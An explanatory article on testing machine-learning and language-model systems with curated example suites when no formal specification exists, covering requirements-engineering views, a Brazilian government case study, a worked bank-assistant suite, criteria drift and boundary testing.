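# Testing machine-learning systems with example cases when no formal specification exists

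## Why learned models are checked with examples

Testing by example means judging a machine-learning system by its outputs on a set of inputs for which people have already decided what a good output would be. A developer runs the system on each input, compares the result with a stored answer or a set of criteria, and uses the outcome to decide whether to release, repair or abandon the system. Developers test spam filters, pedestrian detectors in cars, and chatbots this way. Programmers of ordinary software also use examples, but they usually have a written description of what the program must do as well. Most of that description is missing for a learned model, so its developers rely much more on examples.

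### Checking a program against its specification

A specification is a statement of required behaviour precise enough to decide whether any output is correct. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, a textbook on building products around learned models, gives the example of a function that takes a year, a month and a day and returns the following date in the Gregorian calendar, or an error if the input is not a real date. This description determines the correct output for every input. For example, the function must return 9 February 2021 for 8 February 2021, and an error for 30 February 2010.

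Each of these pairs is a test case, which consists of one input and either its expected output or the criteria for judging the output. Whatever decides whether an output is correct is called an oracle. For the date function, the oracle can be a programmer who works out the answer by hand, or another date library that the programmer trusts.

Running test cases is a common form of verification, which means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. Nobody can test a date function on every date, so it may still fail on untested dates even if every test passes. A single wrong date is clearly a bug, even if the team decides it isn't worth fixing. No one would consider it enough to report that the function is 99% accurate.

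Validation, unlike verification, checks whether the system does what its users and owners need, whether or not anyone wrote those needs down. A date function can pass verification but be useless to a customer who works with the Hebrew calendar.

Kästner adds that comprehensive formal specifications are also rare in ordinary software, where engineers rely on vague descriptions, conversation and a lot of testing. Machine learning therefore differs from ordinary software partly in degree. But people who disagree about a loosely described tax calculation can consult the tax code, while they have no comparable reference for what a photograph shows.

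### What changes when behaviour comes from data

To build a model, developers collect inputs, such as photographs, and label each one with the answer that people consider right, such as "stop sign" or "no stop sign". A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs mostly match the labels. Nobody writes the rule that leads from pixels to answer. The algorithm finds a rule that fits the collected photographs, and the developers hope it will also fit other photographs. Kästner describes this as a move from deductive to inductive reasoning. Strong patterns in data can suggest a rule but cannot guarantee that it holds in general.

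Learned models are checked with examples when there is no precise rule to check them against. Berry's *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, whose conference version appeared in 2022, uses stop signs as an example. The instruction "return only images that contain stop signs" is easy to state, but nobody has an actionable specification that picks out all such images and no others. People sort these images with little effort but cannot say how they do it. The definition "a red octagon with the word STOP in white" leaves out a sign half under snow and a sign seen from the side, and a definition loose enough to include them may also include a picture of a sign on a T-shirt.

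Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, describe the same problem with pedestrians, who may be young or old and may carry bags or umbrellas. The problem affects an international standard for software quality, which measures functional correctness as $1 - A/B$, where $A$ is the number of incorrect functions and $B$ is the number of functions considered. For a pedestrian detector, nobody can fix $B$, because "detect pedestrians" might be one function or a great many. Nobody can count $A$ precisely either, because a tiny change to an image can flip the output. Across the whole standard, Kuwajima and colleagues paired each countable element with each characteristic of learned models, and found that the characteristic interfered with the measurement in only 20 of 1,464 pairs.

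A request to "classify the proposals by theme" also lacks a rule, but because people have not yet agreed on the right answers. The request comes from a Brazilian government project that Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026) followed for 15 months in *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*. It does not tell a developer what a theme is, where the list of themes should come from, how accurate the sorting has to be or who decides whether it is acceptable. People mostly agree on what counts as a stop sign even though they cannot write the rule, so developers can use labelled photographs to record that agreement. Labelled proposals do not help until someone has chosen the themes.

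The main difficulty in both cases is the lack of a specification, not randomness. Kästner points out that most trained models return the same output every time for the same input, so running a cancer classifier a hundred times on one scan does not help determine the right diagnosis. Randomness does complicate testing for chatbots that pick their words partly at random, but they would still lack a specification without it.

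### What a held-out average hides

The standard check in machine learning is to estimate a model's average accuracy on a held-out test set, which is labelled data drawn in the same way as the training data but kept out of training. The separation matters because a model with enough adjustable numbers can memorise its training data like a lookup table and be useless on other data. Developers usually also set aside validation data for choosing between versions of the model, though this has little to do with validation in the sense above. They then use the test set, ideally only once, for the final estimate.

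A test accuracy of 90% is a useful estimate of how often the model will agree with the labels on more data of the same kind. It provides little information about which inputs make up the other 10%, or how much they matter.

Kästner describes a screening population in which one patient in 2,000 has cancer. A program that always predicts "no cancer" is right more than 99.9% of the time but misses every patient with cancer. An average can also hide a high error rate for one group of people. *Model Testing beyond Accuracy*, a set of 2025 lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University, cites a March 2020 newspaper report that speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft misidentified 35% of Black speakers' words and did much better with white speakers. If Black speakers contribute a small share of the test recordings, those errors have little effect on the overall error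 rate.

Shortcuts are harder to spot because they raise the average score. According to Kästner, some cancer models learned to use the scanner's identification number, which appears in the image. Hospitals use mobile scanners for patients too ill to move, and those patients more often have cancer, so the number predicts the label. It predicts equally well in training data and in held-out data from the same hospital, so only data from a place with different scanners and practices would reveal the shortcut.

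DeepMind (2019) notes that training on one set of data and testing on another reveals average-case performance, but developers also need acceptable worst-case performance. Kuwajima and colleagues, who write about automated driving, hold that the worst case matters more than the average case when a system's failure can kill people.

Developers therefore also build an example suite (also called a golden set or an eval suite), which is a curated and versioned collection of test cases used to judge a system. They include each case because they want to know how the system handles it, whereas the cases in a held-out test set are drawn at random. The Carnegie Mellon slides illustrate the benefit with a voice assistant. "Call mom" has to work nearly every time, but users will forgive a failure on "Add asafetida to my shopping list". The slides describe a collection of inputs that must work, such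 as "Call mom", as the closest thing a model has to unit tests, which are small tests of single functions in ordinary software.

### What takes the specification's place

Researchers in requirements engineering disagree about what status examples have when a team chooses them to judge a model. Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that works out and records what a system should do.

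Kuwajima and colleagues, two of whose authors worked at the car-parts maker Denso and the third at Denso and the Tokyo Institute of Technology, propose that the test data should be the requirements specification and the training data the design specification. Their complaint about current practice is that teams gather whatever data they can, split it, and call one part the test. Both parts then resemble each other, and nobody knows how either relates to the roads on which the car will drive. They would reverse the order. The developer and the customer first agree on the conditions in which the system will operate and on how common each one is. Next they state the performance they require under each condition, and only then does anyone collect test data to match. Their illustration, for a model that tells pedestrians from vehicles, comes to this:

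| Condition | Share of test data | Pedestrians it must classify correctly | Vehicles it must classify correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, day | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Fine, night | 30% | 85% | 85% |
| Rainy, day | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Rainy, night | 10% | 85% | 85% |

The daytime rows are weighted towards pedestrians because many people are out walking by day. Engineers then assemble training data to meet the table's requirements, looking for the model's weak points and adding data where it does badly. Kuwajima and colleagues think the test data is not enough to establish robustness, which needs a separate check, such as measuring how much an image can be disturbed before the model gives a wrong answer.

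The table has two gaps. First, as Kuwajima and colleagues acknowledge, there is no organised method for describing an operating environment or for showing that the test data covers it. One catalogue of computer-vision hazards that they cite has 1,469 entries, and combinations of conditions multiply quickly. Second, the table specifies how often the model must recognise a pedestrian but doesn't define "pedestrian", so the people who label the images decide what counts as one.

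Berry argues that if no complete rule exists, what humans do in practice has to count as correct, and the specification must describe how closely the system should imitate them. Such a specification includes the measures used in the evaluation, their acceptable values, and enough about the setting to explain why those values are acceptable. For a system that finds images with stop signs, Berry uses recall, the percentage of the images with stop signs that the system returns, and precision, the percentage of the returned images that actually have one.

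Take 1,000 images, of which 200 contain a stop sign. The system returns 400 images, and 190 of them are right. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{190}{200} = 95\%, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{190}{400} = 47.5\%.$$

Whether this is good enough depends on how the output is used. If a team wants the images to train another model, the system is acceptable, because people can look through the 400 and discard the 210 mistakes, which is much quicker than searching all 1,000. The same system with the same scores would be dangerous in a self-driving car. Nobody would have time to check its output before the car braked, and more than half of its detections are false, so the car would keep stopping for nothing and other drivers would run into the back of it.

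Berry suggests basing the acceptable values on human performance, by averaging the recall and precision of the experts who label the reference images. Berry guesses that both averages are about 99% for stop signs and says that someone should test the guess. If it is right, the system in the example falls short even in the easy setting, because checking the 400 images removes false finds but cannot recover the ten signs that the system missed. Even a car that matches the human average could miss signs that no human would miss, because an average does not show which signs were missed.

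Berry ties the parts together with a formula from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two researchers in requirements engineering:

$$D, S \vdash R$$

Here $R$ is the requirement, what people want to be true in the world; $S$ is the specification of the system; and $D$ is the set of assumptions about its surroundings. The formula means that if the assumptions hold and the system meets its specification, the requirement holds. In the stop-sign case, $R$ is "return only images that contain stop signs, as well as a human would", and $S$ consists of the measures and their thresholds. Berry insists that for a learned model, the formula has to be checked by observation rather than by logical proof, and that deciding whether it holds will take engineering judgement. For example, a team may have to decide what to do if one measure just misses its threshold and the others clear theirs.

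Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, use the same formula to interpret failures. They consider it unrealistic to specify a learned system completely in advance, and instead make revisions in response to each failure. In a driving simulator, their automatic braking system failed with small children, with pedestrians crossing from left to right, and in bad weather. A team can respond by changing the system ($S$), restating the requirement ($R$), or declaring that the system is not for use in extreme fog ($D$), but the failed test case alone does not determine which response to choose.

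Kästner goes further and doubts that there is anything to verify. The 2020 essay "Machine Learning is Requirements Engineering" makes this argument, and the textbook develops it. A training algorithm generalises from data to a model, much as a requirements engineer interviews people with conflicting needs and generalises from their answers to a specification. On this view, the model takes the place of the specification. Turning it into running software is routine, and the software libraries that do so have their own specifications and ordinary tests. The remaining task is validation, which means checking whether the model suits the people who will use it. Asking whether the training data was representative is like asking whether the engineer talked to everyone concerned. Kästner would drop the phrase "model bug" and speak instead of how well a model fits its purpose. Kästner concedes that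 people can read a specification and object to it but cannot read most models, and this is the weakest point of the comparison.

These accounts differ on what a passed test establishes. Kuwajima and colleagues would call it verification, because the parties agreed on the test data beforehand. Berry treats it as evidence that someone still has to weigh. Kästner would say that it bears on the model's usefulness, not its correctness. They also differ on training data, which Kuwajima and colleagues treat as a design document, Berry as part of the specification, and Kästner as something like a pile of interview notes.

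This disagreement is partly about words, but it affects how to judge a detector that meets every figure in the table above and then performs badly on real streets. If the test data is the requirement, the supplier has delivered what the customer ordered, and whoever wrote the order is at fault, but if testing is validation, the detector has failed. Someone building an example suite can agree on conditions and figures in advance, as Kuwajima and colleagues advise, write down the setting that justifies them, as Berry does, and keep in mind Kästner's point that the agreed figures may be wrong.

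### A project in which nobody had settled the answers

This advice assumes that people can agree. The project that Ferreira and colleagues studied shows how hard that can be. Brazil's national platform for public participation has collected more than 60,000 proposals from citizens since 2023, and a team of data scientists set out to sort them by theme. The study covers January 2025 to March 2026 and draws on 43 artifacts (issues, code commits, notebooks, presentations and meeting notes) and interviews with six participants. From the artifacts, Ferreira and colleagues reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria, of which 38 (40%) had appeared explicitly in an issue or meeting note. The other 57, including all 17 criteria for the project's success, guided the work, but nobody had recorded them as requirements.

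The themes caused the most trouble. Several people had worked on a draft dictionary of categories, and it seemed nearly finished when someone objected, "that's not at all what I want, from a business point of view". The team eventually adapted an existing government vocabulary. The director of the body that had requested the work considered it merely the best one available, and criticised it as "the language of the administration, not the language of the citizen". It still let the project continue, because the team could now train a classifier on labelled proposals and calculate its accuracy against reference labels. The project therefore had an oracle, but had chosen it largely for its official standing. A classifier could agree with that vocabulary perfectly and still sort proposals in a way that their writers would find strange, and no interviewee reported checking the categories with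 citizens.

The participants also did not agree on a threshold for acceptable performance. One expected "a high hit rate" but admitted that "we hadn't defined what that would ...". Another remarked that the other parties could not tell what the result meant from the F1 score, a single number that combines precision and recall. Domain experts looked at samples and judged the classification "still very far off", but did not say what would be good enough.

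People found it easier to react to outputs than to state requirements. When the interviewer showed the former director a table of results, the director asked, "But do they only accept one tag?", meaning whether a proposal could belong to several themes. In related work on Brazil's Climate Plan, a ministry agreed with the themes produced by a prototype built on commercial AI services. That output then became the target for the team's own models, which had "to at least handle this". Ferreira and colleagues say this suggests specification by example. However, only one interviewee reported the Climate Plan episode, and it did not involve the theme classifier.

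The study has other limits. Its first author was an engineer on the team, conducted the interviews and did most of the analysis. The collection contains few documents from the government side, and one project cannot show how common such problems are. The finding about thresholds still looks solid because both the artifacts and the interviews support it. Ferreira and colleagues recommend that teams agree early with domain experts on how to review samples, including an explicit acceptance threshold.

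### The example suite as an executable specification

A proposal from the same year would turn that recommendation into the specification itself. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, defines an "evaluation-led specification" as

$$\mathcal{S} = (D_{\text{eval}}, \{m_j\}, \{\tau_j\}),$$

where $D_{\text{eval}}$ is a golden set, each $m_j$ is a measure such as accuracy, response time or cost, and each $\tau_j$ is the threshold for that measure. For products built on language models, the specification also takes in rubrics, which are written guides for scoring an answer. A system is acceptable if it meets every threshold on the golden set:

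$$\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{S}) = \{\, c : m_j(B(c), D_{\text{eval}}) \le \tau_j \ \text{for all } j \,\}.$$

The symbol $\le$ means "at least as good as", whether higher or lower values of the measure are better. $B(c)$ is the behaviour of a whole configuration $c$, made up of the code, the data, the model, any prompt (the written instructions given to a language model) and the computing environment. Alenezi groups these together because changing any one of them can alter what the system does. The team keeps the specification under version control, like code, and runs it throughout the system's life. The team also has to revise the examples and thresholds as the world changes, because a system that was acceptable last year can become unacceptable without anyone changing it.

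Alenezi's formula combines the test data of Kuwajima and colleagues with Berry's measures and thresholds, and has the advantage that a computer can run it. It leaves out Berry's account of the setting, so a reader who sees $\tau_j = 95\%$ cannot tell why 95% is enough. It is also a weaker specification than the one for the date function, which defined the right answer for every date. Alenezi's formula evaluates a system by its scores on the chosen examples and does not determine whether any particular output outside them is correct.

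There is little evidence for the proposal so far. Alenezi argues from a synthesis of earlier literature, reports no trial of the method, and concedes that the size of the benefits remains "insufficiently quantified". The Brazilian project suggests where a trial would be difficult. Its team could have written the software for such a specification fairly easily, but the evaluation set $D_{\text{eval}}$ needed themes that the parties accepted, and someone with the authority to do so had to set each threshold $\tau_j$.

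## Collecting and writing the test cases

Most teams start with what practitioners call a vibe check, in which someone types a handful of inputs into the system, reads the outputs and decides whether they look right. This develops into an example suite when the team starts to keep the inputs, agree on verdicts and write down the reasons for them.

### Informal checks and their limits

For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on existing language models, at organisations from tiny startups to Fortune 500 companies. They list ten practices. Seventeen participants collected feedback from users, 15 worked with domain experts, 13 tried automated tests and 12 described vibe checks, which one participant called "irreplaceable". Three more practices concern the design of an evaluation: turning impressions into criteria, choosing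 measures and building reusable tools. The other three are organisational, such as persuading colleagues that evaluation deserves time and money.

Some vibe checks are quite systematic. The designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same prompt for different characters, asked whether each result sounded like the character, and recorded a score out of ten in a spreadsheet. A data scientist first looked at outputs informally to decide what mattered, then generated a larger batch with different models and settings for users to rate.

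Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) found a similar reliance on human judgement at Microsoft in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*. They interviewed 26 people and received 332 survey responses, of which 182 went on to the questions about language models. Among the respondents, 76.6% reported manual effort, 46.5% said teams chose metrics ad hoc, and 36.3% said teams lacked proper ways to evaluate. (Van der Maden and colleagues misread the 76.6% as the share of teams' effort that goes into manual testing.) One interviewee said the hardest thing was answering "What is a bug?", which had started many arguments.

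Teams that build agents work in much the same way. An agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out a task over several steps, with tools such as a search engine or a database. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed the developers of 86 deployed agents and found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. They also report that 75% of teams used expert feedback or A/B tests, which compare two versions on real users, instead of formal benchmarks. These percentages are rough because Nahar and colleagues received replies from fewer than 3% of the people they emailed, and Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks.

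The main argument for informal checks is that they reveal qualities nobody had thought to specify. One participant in van der Maden and colleagues' study kept a list of what they had liked and disliked in outputs, then turned it into explicit criteria. Van der Maden and colleagues conclude that such judgement is a necessary adaptation to language models, and that researchers should support it instead of waiting for better metrics to replace it. A general-purpose model comes with no test data for a particular product, users can reasonably disagree about quality, and a familiar score often doesn't show what to fix. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, concedes that teams can get "surprisingly far" at first with manual testing and intuition.

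According to Anthropic, teams that rely on informal checks often reach a breaking point when users complain that an agent feels worse after an update and the developers can only guess whether it is. The results of informal checks also depend on who does them. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) describes how users write test prompts that suit their own needs and judge the answers by personal standards, so two people's impressions of a model may be based on different tasks.

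Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, heard about both the speed and the drawbacks from five practitioners in Korea, whose products included banking chatbots and summaries of call-centre conversations. On one team, three developers held sessions of an hour or two, tried about 100 queries in total, and finalized the prompt if the results looked good. Another team wanted people to review outputs in every cycle but could do so only about once a month. The test inputs were often just a list in a shared document.

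The interviews show that practitioners value informal checks, but not how many faults those checks catch. Van der Maden and colleagues relied on what people said about their own work and did not compare the resulting products. Still, the arguments for informal checks and for stored test cases are compatible. A person trying out the system can notice a fault that no test covers, and the team can then store a test case to check for that fault again later.

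Keeping the case also helps teams turn evaluation results into improvements. Seventeen of the 19 participants in van der Maden and colleagues' study had results that they could not use in this way. One team learned from a tester that its chatbot seemed patronising, but could not tell whether to change its tone, answer length or persona. Another participant asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5 for "groundedness", meaning how well the answers stuck to the source documents, and got no answer beyond monitoring the trend. The prompt, the model, its settings and the document search can all affect such a score. Van der Maden and colleagues advise teams to change one thing at a time and record the effect, and to ask domain experts why an output fails. They drew this advice from the more successful teams and have not tested it, but it gives a good reason to store explanations along with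 verdicts.

### Where the first cases come from

Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple cases drawn from real failures. A suite of this size is enough early in development, when a change to the system tends to have a large effect, but teams often delay because they think they need hundreds of cases. Detecting smaller effects takes more cases.

The easiest test cases to collect are those people already check by hand before a release. Once the product has users, the team can add failures from the bug tracker and the support queue, starting with those that hurt users most. Real inputs are not always available. At Microsoft, privacy rules often kept developers from reading customers' conversations, and 42.1% of Nahar and colleagues' respondents said that test cases depended heavily on synthetic data, often written by a language model. Synthetic inputs can be used when real ones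 are missing, but they may not resemble what customers type.

Take a bank that puts a support assistant on its website. The assistant's prompt tells it to answer questions about finance and politely decline all others. Lee and Kahng use an assistant like this to illustrate their work, and the credit-score question in the table is theirs. The bank's first six cases might look like this:

| Case | Customer's message | What a passing answer does | Where the case came from |
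|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "What does it cost to send money to Canada?" | Gives the fee from the current price list | Manual check before each release |
| 2 | "I paid twice for the same football tickets. Can I get one payment back?" | Explains how to dispute a payment | Support queue |
| 3 | "Who won the football last night?" | Declines and says what the assistant can help with | Manual check before each release |
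| 4 | "Write a cover letter for my application to a law firm." | Declines and says what the assistant can help with | Chat log |
| 5 | "Is the savings account at the bank next door better than yours?" | Describes the bank's own account and makes no claim about the competitor's | Request from the marketing department |
| 6 | "How should I manage my credit score while preparing for job applications?" | Reviewers disagree | Customer complaint |

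The assistant should not answer cases 3 and 4. Without such cases, a team could raise its score by making the assistant answer everything. Anthropic faced this problem when it added web search to its chatbot. The developers wanted the model to search for the weather but to answer "who founded Apple?" from memory. To find a balance, they needed cases of both kinds and many rounds of changes to the prompts and the cases.

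Lee and Kahng's interviewees included irrelevant questions because customers "try anything", whether from curiosity or to find the chatbot's limits. The bank therefore has to check that the assistant recognises such questions and refuses them helpfully. Some of the interviewees' clients also had their own rules, such as a ban on mentioning competitors' products, and case 5 is based on a milder rule of that kind.

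Cases 2 and 3 both mention football, but only case 2 concerns a payment, so an assistant that declines every message about sport will fail it. Extreme cases, such as a message in three languages or an attempt to trick the assistant, can come later.

The suite should also contain cases that the assistant currently fails. A Microsoft employee told Nahar and colleagues that engineers tend to expect a 100% pass rate, as they would from unit tests, but that 63 failures may simply show the limits of the system. If the bank keeps only the cases its assistant already passes, the suite will show when the assistant gets worse but not where it needs to improve.

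### Agreeing on a verdict

Anthropic considers a test case ready if two domain experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on an output. The experts should also be able to do the task themselves. If they can't, a failure may be due to a flaw in the case. Auditors of Terminal-Bench, a public collection of tasks for coding agents, found that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the automatic check required it to be in a particular place, so an agent could write a good script and still fail.

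Case 6 fails the two-expert test. Suppose the assistant refused to answer because the question was about employment. A reviewer from the support desk would pass the refusal, since the customer is asking about a job search and the instruction in the prompt is to decline anything outside finance. A reviewer from the lending department would fail it, because credit scores are plainly the bank's business. Both have read the instruction correctly, but it does not cover questions that are about both finance and something else.

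The bank needs a new written rule, because a majority vote would settle only case 6 and the same disagreement would recur when a customer asked about credit scores and renting a flat. In Lee and Kahng's version of the rule, the assistant should always answer questions about credit scores, even when the customer mentions a job, housing or another life event.

The bank can try this rule on similar messages before adopting it. The rule works for "Will a landlord see my credit score?" but is unclear for "Write a cover letter that explains my low credit score." A reader could take it to mean that the assistant should write the letter, although in case 4 the correct behavior is not to write cover letters. A better rule would be: "Answer the part of a question that concerns money or credit, whatever the customer's reason for asking, and decline the rest." The assistant would then explain how to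 improve the score and decline to write the letter. The verdicts on the first five cases stay the same.

When a case fails the two-expert test, the bank should first look for a rule that resolves the disagreement, and drop the case only if nobody can find one. Disagreements tend to arise where the instructions are incomplete, so deleting every disputed case would leave a suite that covers only the behaviour everyone already understood.

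Once the bank has settled case 6, its full record might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | "How should I manage my credit score while preparing for job applications?" |
| Pass criteria | Gives sound general advice on credit scores; does not refuse because the customer mentions a job; gives no advice on the applications |
| Reference answer | "Pay your bills on time, keep card balances well below their limits and check your credit report for mistakes. I can't help with the applications themselves." |
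| Reason | Credit scores are the bank's business, whatever the customer's reason for asking (rule 7) |
| Tags | credit; jobs; mixed question |
| History | Reviewers disagreed; the head of support decided; rule 7 added in version 4 of the suite |

The reference answer is an output that the team knows to be acceptable. It shows that the case is solvable and lets the team check the grader, the procedure that compares an output with the criteria and returns a pass, a fail or a score. If the grader fails the reference answer, the grader is wrong. Anthropic adds that when a strong model fails a case on every one of many attempts, the case is more likely to be broken than the model. For an open question like case 6, the reference answer is only one of many good answers, so the record also needs criteria.

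Experts are expensive, and writing long reference answers takes them a lot of time. Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, asked experts to criticise answers instead. They showed 411 finance professionals sets of three model-written business briefs and asked which was best and how to improve it. Each comparison was meant to take under five minutes, and the professionals produced 3,853 critiques covering 520 queries. A language model then revised the briefs, either using the written critiques or seeing only the votes and guessing the reasons for them. In a blind comparison, 100 other professionals rated both kinds of revision above the original briefs that the experts had liked best. Most of the gain came where the original was weak.

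The two kinds of revision scored about equally overall. The written critiques led to improvements that drew more on knowledge of finance, while the votes alone worked better for removing irrelevant material. The revised briefs were compared with model-written ones, so the results do not show that they are as good as an expert's own work. The method fits what Ferreira and colleagues saw in the Brazilian project, where people found it easier to react to outputs than to state requirements.

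Tags let the bank report results by slice, a named subset of cases that share a property, such as all the questions that mix finance with another subject. This shows failures within a slice that a good overall average could hide. Tags also help the team find every case that a new rule might affect.

Like the specification that Alenezi proposes, the suite needs version control, because a pass rate means little unless people know which cases and rules produced it. It also needs an owner who decides disputes and removes cases that no longer apply. After trying several arrangements, Anthropic settled on a dedicated team that maintains the testing software, while product teams and domain experts write most of the cases. Anthropic also encourages product managers and salespeople to contribute, since they know what customers want. At the bank, the support desk could add cases each week and the head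 of support could approve new rules.

### Growing the suite and the prompt together

When the bank adopts rule 7, it has to change the assistant's prompt as well as the suite. Lee and Kahng built a system that links the two changes. A language model reads the current prompt and generates inputs that the prompt may not handle clearly. The developer marks the assistant's response to each input as correct or incorrect, and for each incorrect response either writes a reason or chooses one of two suggested reasons. The system then generates three similar inputs so that the developer can see whether the reason applies more widely. Next, it proposes a revised prompt, which the developer can accept, edit or reject. All the labelled inputs go into the suite, and the system runs the new prompt on the whole suite. A model judge, a language model used as a grader, suggests verdicts that the developer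 can override.

Lee and Kahng first tested the system without human users. Their task was content moderation, meaning deciding which comments to allow on a student forum and a restaurant review site. Four simulated developers applied fixed rules, one of which rejected all profanity while another tolerated slang and harsh language. The experiment compared three ways of inventing inputs:

| Method | Share of inputs that the model got wrong under a given developer's rules | Share that it got wrong under at least one developer's rules |
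|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kahng's system | 0.635 | 0.917 |
| Asking for inputs that would make the model fail | 0.497 | 0.677 |
| Asking for typical inputs | 0.031 | not reported |

Typical inputs are inefficient for finding faults, since a developer would have to label about 32 of them to find one failure. The advantage over asking for difficult inputs is much smaller, and Lee and Kahng themselves call the two methods' first-column results comparable. A suite full of invented failures also can't be used to estimate how often real users will encounter one.

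Another experiment tested whether the reasons and the similar inputs improve the revised prompt. Accuracy on 20 real comments that the system had not used began at 0.403. One revision raised it to 0.428 without those two steps and to 0.502 with them. In a separate run of eight cycles, accuracy rose from 0.408 to 0.517 after the first cycle, climbed slowly to a peak of 0.591 after the seventh and ended at 0.588. The steps helped, but the final prompts were still poor, because each comment is either acceptable or not and tossing a coin would give an average accuracy of 0.5.

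Lee and Kahng then recruited 16 people through university mailing lists, all of whom used AI services often and had some training in machine learning. Each participant spent up to ten minutes writing a moderation prompt with the full system and up to ten with a plain version, working on a different website each time. The plain version let them edit the prompt and add inputs by hand but offered no generated inputs or suggestions. After each task, participants labelled 20 real comments, eight of them borderline, and Lee and Kahng compared these labels with the model's decisions under the participant's final prompt.

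| Measure | Full system | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the participant's labels (F1 score) | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Average number of cases in the suite | 14.19 | 7.94 |
| Share of test inputs that exposed a failure | 51.9% | 26.7% |
| Share of 24 content categories that the suite covered | 58% | 49% |
| Average length of the prompt in words | 111.1 | 81.2 |
| Prompts that included concrete examples | 9 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
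| Prompts that stated exceptions or constraints | 13 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Average number of policy statements in the prompt | 3.31 | 3.00 |
| Average number of saved prompt versions | 4.31 | 3.88 |
| Average number of the 20 decisions that changed from the starting prompt | 4.25 | 3.25 |

The differences in F1 score ($p = 0.024$), suite size and prompt length were statistically significant. The differences in the last three rows were not, although four people using the plain version ended up with prompts that changed none of the 20 decisions. Participants were more satisfied with the full system, and 13 of the 16 agreed or strongly agreed that it helped them adapt the AI to their own criteria, compared with four for the plain version.

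This evidence is encouraging, but the study was small. The full system added several kinds of help at once, so the study with people cannot show which of them mattered. Some participants complained that the generated inputs were too similar, and that they had to call borderline responses either correct or incorrect. One worried that users might "give up on thinking for themselves" and let the model judge decide. The F1 scores are also harder to interpret because participants labelled the comments after using each version, and working through hard cases may have changed their idea of what was acceptable.

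### When the standard moves

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this kind of change directly and named it criteria drift. People need criteria to judge outputs, but they also discover their criteria by judging. The researchers watched nine experienced practitioners evaluate a model that had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. The participants used a tool that suggested criteria, collected their thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades, and chose automatic checks that agreed with those grades.

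Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two participants began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Others had a rule against hashtags and then had to decide whether it ruled out "Nike" when the tweet said "#Nike".

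Early verdicts are therefore less reliable than they look. Suppose the bank's reviewers at first pass any polite refusal, including a bare "I can't help with that." After 30 conversations, they notice that the better refusals tell customers what the assistant can do, and start requiring this. Cases 3 and 4 now include the requirement, but the reviewers judged their first dozen refusals by the older standard. If the bank checks a grader against those verdicts, it will penalise the grader for applying the current rule.

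Trying to stay consistent can make this worse. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study twice gave an output a bad grade to match earlier grades, even though the output did not seem bad. The bank would do better to revisit the earlier verdicts. Each record should show which version of the rules the reviewers applied. When a rule changes, the owner can then use the tags to find the affected cases and have people judge them again. Shankar and colleagues suggest something similar, and compare it to teachers who revise a marking scheme partway through a pile of assignments and then regrade the ones already marked.

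It also helps to look at some outputs before settling on the criteria. One participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first, and the two who graded some outputs before choosing criteria found it very useful. Only a few people reported this, but reading 20 outputs takes little time.

Reviewers should also record why a standard changed, so that others can judge whether the change was justified. When the bank's reviewers ask for more helpful refusals, they have learned something about what customers need. The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns could be more worrying, because the participants made it after seeing what the model tended to produce. Loosening a standard may be sensible if the original was too strict for the purpose. But if reviewers loosen it because the model keeps failing, the pass rate will rise without any improvement in the product.

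It is unclear whether criteria eventually stop changing. Participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, and Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that another hour or two might have been enough. They doubt it, because people changed their criteria in response to the outputs they saw, and a new model or prompt will produce different ones. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep raising questions that earlier rulings did not answer. The bank should therefore expect to review some old verdicts whenever it replaces its assistant's model, even if its policy on finance questions has not changed.

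## Adding extreme and boundary cases

The bank's first six cases are messages that customers often send or have already complained about. A system can do well on such cases and still fail badly in conditions that the suite leaves out. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), a report from the American motoring club AAA, describes such a failure. In 2019, the club tested four car models that brake automatically for pedestrians. Some did adequately in daylight, but none avoided the pedestrian dummy at night, when about three-quarters of US pedestrian deaths happen. Recent versions of the same models avoided 60% of collisions in night-time tests.

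Teams look for such failures by testing extreme cases, which are inputs at or beyond the edge of the expected range, or rare and difficult combinations of conditions.

### Finding the edges

The tester first lists the input's dimensions, which are the properties that can vary and might affect the output. For the bank's assistant, these include the length of the message, its language, the amount of money involved and the number of questions. For each dimension, the tester picks the smallest and largest values the assistant should handle, and a value just beyond each.

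Suppose the bank allows transfers of up to $10,000. The tester asks about sending $0.01 and $10,000, and the assistant should quote a fee for each. The tester also asks about $0 and $10,000.01, and the assistant should explain the limits. If the fee changes at $1,000, that amount is also a boundary, so the tester adds $1,000 and $1,000.01. A dimension such as language has no smallest or largest value, so the tester lists its categories and includes the unusual ones.

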